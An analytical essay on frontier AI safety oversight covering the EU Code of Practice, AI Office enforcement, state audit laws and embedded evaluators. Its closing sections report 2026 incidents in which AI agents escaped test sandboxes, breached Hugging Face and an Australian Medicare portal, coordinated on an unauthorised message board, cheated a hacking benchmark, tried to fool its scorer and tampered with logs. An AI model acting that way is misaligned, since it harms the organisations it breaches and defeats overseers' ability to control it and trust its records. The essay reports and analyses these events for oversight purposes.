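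*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. It recorded the supporting passage and the reasoning for each score. The median company scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

They also calculated that a company adopting the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The table shows how this varied, alongside a provision of the Code on a similar subject.

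| Area | Median company | Best practices combined | Related provision of the Code |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | An executive outside research and products monitors risk |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% | Security protects against insiders and capable hackers |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% | The company searches for risks beyond the four on the list |
| Analysing risk | 17% | 39% | The company estimates how likely and severe the harm is |

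These scores should be much higher if the drafters had mainly written down what companies already did. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The Code calls for some version of each. The drafters could have found most of the governance measures somewhere in the industry, but they could also have found them in banking, which has long had risk officers and auditors. On risk analysis, even the companies' best efforts combined left most of the criteria unmet.

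This is indirect evidence. The criteria are not the Code's own, and the study came out five months after the Code, so companies could have revised some of their policies in response to the Code. The scores also cover only what companies wrote, and a team may do more or less than its employer publishes. Even a closer match between a policy and the Code would not show that the measure works, or which came first, since both could have borrowed from older industries.

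It seems that in-house work gave the drafters an outline and some evidence that parts of it were practical, while much of the rest had to come from elsewhere. Policy drafting for companies now also borrows from the Code. The *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) from METR, formerly ARC Evals, is a model policy for an imaginary developer that draws mainly on the Code and only secondarily on existing company policies. A provider with no policy could start from it.

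The Code also relies on the industry less visibly, through its definitions. It often tells companies to do what is "appropriate". They can satisfy this by following best practice, which the glossary defines as what providers of the most advanced models accept as best. The standard can therefore rise or fall with the industry's practice, as under SB 1047. Some provisions partly limit this by requiring companies to match the "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice.

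### Company influence on the drafts

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which began in September 2024. The chairs for the safety chapter included Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that about 1,000 participants could comment. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other groups heavily outnumbered model developers.

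But the developers had better access. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, found that the chairs held separate workshops for them. Nearly half of the reported invitees, fifteen in all, were American companies. Other participants could not attend these workshops, and sources said they never received the promised minutes. In their own meetings, these participants had to submit questions beforehand and vote on which ones the organisers should answer. They could not unmute themselves or use a chat. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant said the organisers told them at that point that only minor changes were possible.

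The Commission's spokesperson replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had the same opportunity through the same channels. That claim is hard to reconcile with the workshops, which the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists among the ways to give feedback. A better defence would be that the Code needed technical detail only the developers had. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the process a possible compromise, because the AI Act had not required the Commission to include civil society.

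Nemitz, a former Commission official, and Oueslati made a more serious accusation in their opinion piece *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025). They wrote that leading American companies had received exclusive access to the latest text near the end of the process. They also argued that the Commission had weakened its own position by treating the companies' signatures as the measure of success, since a company could then threaten not to sign. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without those signatures.

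The clearest change concerned large-scale illegal discrimination, which the second draft listed among the risks that companies had to assess. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the drafters to make assessing it optional, and the third draft did so. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) blamed the change on a narrow reading of the Act, which itself mentions harmful bias. The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) pointed out that an international scientific report already counted discrimination among the established harms of general-purpose AI.

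The final text partly reversed this change. Discrimination is not one of the four compulsory risks, but companies must consider it when they look for other risks. Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm, describes this as an attempt at compromise. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, said that providers had "obtained important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

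The timing and the identical wording suggest that lobbying weakened the third draft, but they don't prove it. The lobbying is poor evidence against safety teams, because the companies complained in their lobby papers about innovation and the limits of the AI Act. Nobody reports that they cited their own safety work as a reason to drop a rule. The fiercest dispute was also about copyright. A non-profit representative said that the industry had resisted external evaluation and risk mitigation too, but that this was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright.

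### Meta, xAI and the smaller signatories

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta has not signed. It had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobby paper. Nemitz and Oueslati write that Meta announced its refusal in February 2025, months before the text, including the safety chapter, was final. Meta must still comply with Article 55 and persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

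xAI signed the safety chapter alone, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on copyright and transparency. A few weeks after the Code appeared, it released a coding model that violated its own safety policy. A signature is therefore weak evidence of a strong safety team, and Meta's refusal is weak evidence that it lacks one.

Many of the other signatories are small, and the safety chapter applies to them only if they offer a model with systemic risk. If they do, they can write shorter reports and ask the AI Office for help arranging external evaluation. Cohere, whose policy scored lowest in the study by Stelling and colleagues, has signed the whole Code. Meeting the safety chapter would take much more work for Cohere than for Anthropic.

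Signatories also have a say in how the Commission applies the Code, through a taskforce chaired by the AI Office. Nemitz and Oueslati think that if a non-signatory's model caused harm, American courts could treat the company's failure to follow the Code as negligence.

### Whether the AI Office can check the work

The Code lets companies choose their tests and justify their conclusions, so its value depends on whether AI Office staff can tell good justifications from bad ones. The Office has more power to check them than anyone in California. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists powers to request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines. According to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), the Commission can also interview company employees in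 an investigation and cut off a model's access to the EU market.

It has few people to use these powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the evaluation unit just before enforcement began. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, citing Politico, gives 37. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* estimates about 35, of the Office's roughly 145 staff, and says the job will probably take more than 150. It attributes the slow hiring largely to EU pay scales, which cannot compete with AI companies' salaries.

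The unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, the period in which the experts wrote the Code. Its new head, Matthieu Delescluse, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience in telecommunications policy, but no direct experience in AI safety. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent scientists supports the Office and the national authorities.

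American meat inspectors were on site every day but mostly could not judge a plant's plan. The AI Office can recruit specialists to judge a plan, but it has too few of them to watch what happens inside each company, so it needs information from the people who do the work. It runs a channel through which engineers, contractors and compliance staff can anonymously report problems and answer follow-up questions. SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors.

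The Office first used its formal powers within a month. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) dates its first requests for information to 29 August, while *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August. One set covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office.

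A company that sends the Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. If the information is not enough, the Office can test the model itself. At most companies, the internal safety team is best able to answer questions about safety tests, so the Office's small staff will begin with that team's account of its own work.

Before enforcement began, researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use its powers early, and Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI said that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its work, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more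 than a fine.

The most visible pressure against enforcement comes from Washington. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission would face the same threat for fining a company with an excellent safety team as for fining one with none.

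## Independent audits and embedded evaluators

A regulator with few staff can have someone else check a company's account of its safety work. In an independent audit, an outside body checks the company against a stated standard, such as a law or the company's own safety framework. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing access inside the company. The EU Code already calls for outside testing of some models. In 2026, Illinois went further and required yearly audits, California passed two laws about auditors, and Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily promised to let evaluators in.

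Outsiders can find problems even when a company's staff are competent and honest. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report assessed the danger from models that automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR could make this criticism only because Anthropic's staff had written down their argument and collected the evidence for it.

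### Who checks whom, and on what terms

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois was the third state to impose safety duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first of the three to require an outside audit. The act uses the same definition of a large developer as California's SB 53 and requires much the same framework and reports. From 2028, large developers must also hire an auditor each year to check their compliance.

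The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. In its report, the auditor must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real power. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

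California's two laws, which Newsom signed on 9 September, don't require audits. Under SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), a state agency has until 2028 to decide how to recognise "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. A company that hires one gets limited legal benefit, because a court can consider the audit if someone sues over harm but need not treat it as decisive. An earlier draft, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, would have created a commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, but the final law has no such commission.

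Under AB 1405, only registered auditors may check the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law from 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They may not audit their own work or assign anyone to an audit who had an important role at the company in the subject being audited in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the audited company for a year after the audit, but the final version only stops them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit.

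Later in September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would embed evaluators with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the bottom tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

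The four assessors that OpenAI signed up in November have different tasks. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developer. METR is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce is looking for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire is analysing what happens inside models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi compares its role to contract work. He also argues that these arrangements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised.

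| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the check compulsory? | Yes, for large developers | No | No | No |
| Standard | The act's duties, including following the company's own framework | State law, or risk as measured by methods the auditor proposes | METR's own assessment of risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about models subverting their developer |
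| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | No right of access, but auditors must report gaps | Close to that of in-house risk staff | Selected models, data, records and researchers |
| Who picks the outsider? | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| Who sees the result? | The public and the state, with redactions | Under AB 1405, the audited company | The public, with narrow redactions | The public, with redactions |

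Companies choose their own evaluators in every case, but they don't always pay them. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic will pay its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, whose specialist AI business Faculty is leading the work. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

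Accenture might not qualify as an auditor under AB 1405, which rules out any business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair independence. Illinois rules out only a "financial interest in the other party" and does not define the phrase. A lawyer could argue that a commercial partnership between two companies gives neither a financial interest in the other.

### Checking one claim

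Suppose Alder, the imaginary large developer from the SB 53 example, says its new model is below its threshold for biological risk. Its framework sets the threshold at 60% on a 200-question test about laboratory work with viruses. These figures are invented.

The auditor begins with Alder's test records, which show 104 correct answers out of 200, or 52%. On a test of that length, chance could plausibly move the score about seven points either way, so the model's real level is probably between 45% and 59%. The claim holds up so far. This step depends completely on in-house staff, who had to write or choose the test, run it and keep the results. If they didn't log every run, the auditor can't tell whether 52% was the only score or the lowest of five.

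Next, the auditor reruns the test. In-house engineers have to supply computing power, help with the software and a version of the model with few safeguards. The auditor writes better prompts, lets the model use a search tool and gets 114 correct answers, or 57%. The plausible range is now about 50% to 64%, which includes the threshold.

The auditor then interviews Alder's testers to find out why the scores differ. One says the team left out the search tool because they had only three days. An outsider could not learn this from the scores, and interviews reveal it only if staff feel free to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that his former colleagues were afraid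 to speak. OpenAI disputes his account.

Publication rules can also limit how useful an interview is. Under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which thezvi quotes, Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Under these terms, an evaluator at Alder might have to leave out the tester's explanation but could still publish the 57%.

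Every step except the last, the finding, needs in-house staff. A careful evaluator would conclude that Alder has not shown its model to be below the threshold, which does not mean the model is above it. METR made this kind of criticism of the Anthropic report.

An auditor under SB 315 might reach a more favourable finding from the same evidence. If Alder's framework tells staff to run the test once, without tools, and compare the score with 60%, Alder has followed its framework. The auditor could mention the rushed test when assessing the company's internal controls, but would still have to report that Alder had substantially complied. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift from relying on developers' own documents to verifying them. The law does require verification, but auditors mostly check whether a company did what its own staff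 decided it should do.

### A second team inside the company

Alder could have discovered the rushed test by itself. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Jonas Schuett (2023) proposes that developers employ auditors who are independent of senior management and report directly to the board. He draws on the Three Lines Model, a standard scheme from the internal audit profession. The first line is the staff who build products and manage the resulting risks. The second is specialists who advise and challenge those staff on risk, and the third is internal auditors who tell the board whether the first two are doing their jobs well.

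An AI safety team usually works in the first two lines of defence, since it designs safeguards, tests models and advises on releases. If it also assured the board that these measures were adequate, it would be assessing its own work. Schuett thinks internal auditors could find risk practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He concedes that they would slow the company down, that senior managers could capture them, and that their usefulness would depend on their ability to recognise bad practice.

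Internal auditors are employees, so they can't replace outside auditors. But they could make an outside auditor's work much easier by insisting that staff log every test run. Most of the companies Stelling and colleagues studied scored zero on internal audit, so an outside auditor would often have to do this groundwork first.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded, has proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how thorough an outside audit is (Brundage and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The highest is continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The institute recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. It wants auditors to have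 deep, secure access to private information and to examine a company's practices as well as its models.

Such a scale would be useful in Illinois because SB 315 only requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, and few exist for frontier AI. Two auditors could both report that a company had substantially complied, one after a week reading its documents and the other after three months rerunning its tests. Each report must describe the auditor's method, but most readers would not know how to compare them.

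### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants must hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years, randomly assigning 473 plants to either the usual system or the new one (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

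In the new system, each plant got a randomly assigned auditor instead of choosing its own. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and independent engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at some plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reductions coming from the dirtiest plants. The experiment introduced most of the changes together, so it cannot fully separate the effect of random assignment from that of central payment or repeat measurements.

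SB 315 leaves in place much of what went wrong in Gujarat. It bars a company from paying for a favourable result, but the company can hire a different auditor the next year, so an auditor who wants the contract again has a reason to be lenient. Illinois could fix part of this fairly easily. It already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the law, and it could collect audit fees in the same way and pay the auditors itself. It could also hire a second team to repeat a sample of each auditor's tests.

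Random assignment of auditors would be harder to copy in AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and a large pool of auditors, but there are only a handful of frontier developers and not many more organisations that can evaluate their models. If only three auditors were qualified, each would expect to audit the same companies repeatedly.

A bigger difference is that pollution can be measured directly. An engineer can put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. At Alder, two honest teams got 52% and 57% from the same model, and neither score directly measures whether the model could help someone cause an epidemic. Repeat tests would expose an auditor who made up results, but not a poor test. The cut in pollution also relied on a regulator that could act on an honest report. SB 315 provides for fines but not for stopping the release of a dangerous model.

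### Cost, scarce expertise and confidentiality

Cost is the easiest common objection to answer. Illinois requires audits only from frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $5 million audit would take less than 1% of it. A more serious problem is that the penalty may be too low. The maximum fine for skipping an audit is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a company could save money by skipping a $5 million audit and paying the fine. A company known for its safety work would probably still comply to protect its reputation, but one with little reputation to lose might not.

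The shortage of expertise is a stronger objection. At a hearing on AB 1405, a representative of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal. She warned that a registry without such standards would lead to poor audits and distrust. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, answered that business depends on audited financial statements and that registered auditors could give the public the same confidence in AI. But AI auditors don't yet have an equivalent of the detailed accounting rules that financial auditors apply.

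Both states have allowed time to develop criteria for auditors. SB 813 requires the agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the companies' staff will help write the criteria for their auditors. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the California laws were the first step towards future audit requirements.

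The small number of evaluators is also a problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says of METR's team, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares its scheme to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He still prefers the arrangement to having no evaluators. A small team can do useful work if it checks a few important claims thoroughly and says which ones it did not check.

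Strict independence rules make the shortage worse, since the people who understand frontier models have often worked for or with the companies. *SecureBio*, a page of notes on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, says that the nonprofit of that name helped create several of the biological tests Anthropic used on the model. A rule like AB 1405's would probably bar SecureBio from auditing a claim that relied on those tests, although few organisations would understand them better. The rule is reasonable, because people tend to miss the flaws in their own work, but it reduces the number of experts who can check a company's tests whenever the company hires one to improve them.

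Confidentiality has caused the most open conflict. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Only weeks earlier, Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control". The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

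Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. The terms METR later got from Anthropic are a fairly good answer to the problem. Anthropic gave up the right to block publication and can request redactions only of narrow categories of information, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR may tell readers what kind of information is missing and whether it thinks the redaction was justified.

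SB 315 protects secrets differently. A company can make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid copying, but it cannot withhold anything the auditor reasonably needs. The act's weak point is that the company can redact even the copy of the audit report it gives the state. The company must keep the full report and explain its redactions, but the act gives an official who doubts the explanation no express right to read the redacted passages.

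### Could voluntary evaluators displace a law?

The companies' pledges can't have displaced these three laws, since Newsom signed the California pair three days before Altman made his promise. Companies influenced the Illinois law while it was a bill. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments responding to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. Lawmakers also delayed some duties, including the yearly audit, until 2028. Some of these changes eased the burden on companies, but they also defined the audit more clearly. The amended bill then passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

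Displacement is more plausible at the federal level. CNBC reports that President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and encouraged them to hire independent auditors under a voluntary accord. In experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, an industry-wide promise of this kind lowered support for strict rules the most. But Trump was discouraging state regulation of AI in December 2025, long before the pledges, so the pledges may have given him an argument for a position he already held.

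Amodei has called for more than voluntary evaluation. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an essay in which he called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties. The tests would cover cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, as well as automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted a government agency with the power to block or withdraw a model, much as aviation regulators must approve an aircraft before it flies. METR has no such power at Anthropic. It can publish a finding that a model is too dangerous to release, but Anthropic decides whether to release it.

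## The agent incidents of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI had both lost control of some of their AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, before they let evaluators in that autumn. OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website in June and into Hugging Face in July. Agents from Anthropic and Google each entered the systems of three organisations. These incidents all happened while the companies were testing their own models, so their staff were best placed to notice them, and the companies decided when to tell anyone.

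The table separates late detection, when a company does not know what its agents have done, from late disclosure, when it knows but has not told the people affected. A blank means the date is not publicly established.

| Agents and target | Event | Company's discovery | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days | Under 1 day |
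| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by the government | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | | | 30 July | | |
| Google, three companies | May | | | | | |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time. It was still 18 June in the United States when that breach happened.

### Hugging Face and the missed warnings

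The July attack began during ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company ran the test in a sandbox with some safeguards switched off to see how much its models could do. The agents found a flaw in a service that supplied software to the sandbox and used it to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might host material relevant to their tasks, found login credentials exposed online, and broke into its systems. Within three days they had administrator-level access to some of its infrastructure and had copied private code and data.

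Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system but could not identify whose it was. The company also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data.

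On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own network. By the next day staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI was slow to detect the attack but quick to disclose it once it understood what had happened, going public on 21 July.

Staff saw signs of trouble well before July. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other in the software service. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the service, responders found that the agents had also taken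 administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took that copy of the service offline, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again the next day and soon exploited a previously unknown flaw.

An internal team had noticed the notes about 46 days before the attack reached Hugging Face, and six days before it did, responders knew that agents had taken over part of OpenAI's own network. The leaders of incident response did not understand that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI says, more mildly, that with hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

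The failure was mostly one of judgement and communication, which can happen at a company however good its experts are. The responders found the source of the scanning, so a lack of technical skill does not explain the failure well. OpenAI also reports that the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. It was not using those guardrails on the models it was testing for dangerous abilities.

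### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked the agent behind the Australian breach to research public spending on medicine, not to take a hacking test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calling the impact "relatively minor".

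OpenAI did not notice the breach at the time. It found the breach only after the Hugging Face attack prompted a search of records from past tests and training runs. That review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The late discovery accounts for up to 54 days of delay.

OpenAI then waited at least 29 more days to tell the government. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed this gap to "validating and investigating the facts". Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, gave a similar reason to an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October, but conceded that the company should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information. He said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and so had looked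 for technical contacts. They emailed an address where the public can report security flaws.

The government shares responsibility with OpenAI for the two weeks between OpenAI's email and the public announcement. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not read the email for almost 36 hours. It took the portal offline on 15 September, but the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear until 19 September. The agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent.

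This case is also the best evidence here that internal staff can matter. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agrees that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. He had an interest in saying so, but the timeline is consistent with his account, because Services Australia began investigating only after it read the email. OpenAI had taken 83 days to alert the federal government. When an agent broke into a New South Wales government system around the end of September, the company alerted the state within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. By October it was monitoring models in real time during tests.

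### Anthropic and Google

Much less is public about the other two companies' incidents. Anthropic disclosed its three breaches on 30 July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported that month. Three models, one of them internal, had entered the organisations' real systems during misconfigured cyber tests dating back to April. At least three months therefore passed between the earliest tests and the disclosure. How much of that delay was slow detection depends on when Anthropic's staff found out about the breaches.

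Dave Orr, the company's head of safeguards, told the Australian committee that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face attack. If that review uncovered the three breaches, most of the delay was probably in detecting them. Orr said the company had found no breaches of Australian government websites.

bzh.life's Ukrainian-language article *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* reports that a Google Gemini model entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind, though Anthropic's tests went back further. Without the dates when Google found the breaches and disclosed them, outsiders cannot judge whether its safety staff did better or worse than OpenAI's, but the missing dates do not mean that Google was slow to do either.

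### Which reporting duties applied

California's SB 53 probably did not require a report of the Hugging Face attack, and the other incidents also seem to fall short of the harm the law covers. If the Medicare breach had qualified and the law's 15-day reporting deadline had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Australia. But the report would have gone to California, and Australia might not have heard of it.

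The EU Code of Practice, which all three companies have signed, is a better fit. It gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack by 25 July, counting from 20 July, and the Medicare breach by 17 August at the latest. It is unsettled whether the breach of a statistics portal outside Europe is serious enough, and whether the duty covers a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Anthropic's and Google's deadlines cannot be calculated without knowing when their staff learned of the breaches.

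In Australia, disclosure was entirely at the companies' discretion, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Kwon said that OpenAI was trying to devise a standard for its own voluntary actions and that a legal framework would set "clear expectations".

Whether the break-in was a crime is also unsettled. ITPro notes that Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, and Marles said the incident raised questions about whether someone had broken the law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the agent broke no current law, but it also reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation does not establish that the conduct was legal.

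### What the companies did without an order

OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days they spent on OpenAI's premises. Two of them worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They write that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so.

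Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, says that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, and they then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheats. They also tried to tamper with logs, which gives any company that relies on such logs to find out what its agents did good reason to worry.

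Six days is a short time to investigate an incident of this size. According to The Decoder, METR said a full investigation could take weeks or months. It would need to establish whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the company's planned fixes would work. One critic objected to the restrictive terms of access and wanted the law to require independent investigations of serious incidents. The investigators could not have forced OpenAI to let them in.

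The companies also paused some of their work. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model that drove the attack. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had also put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In February Anthropic had withdrawn its general pledge to pause, but it still paused this work when its own agents caused trouble.

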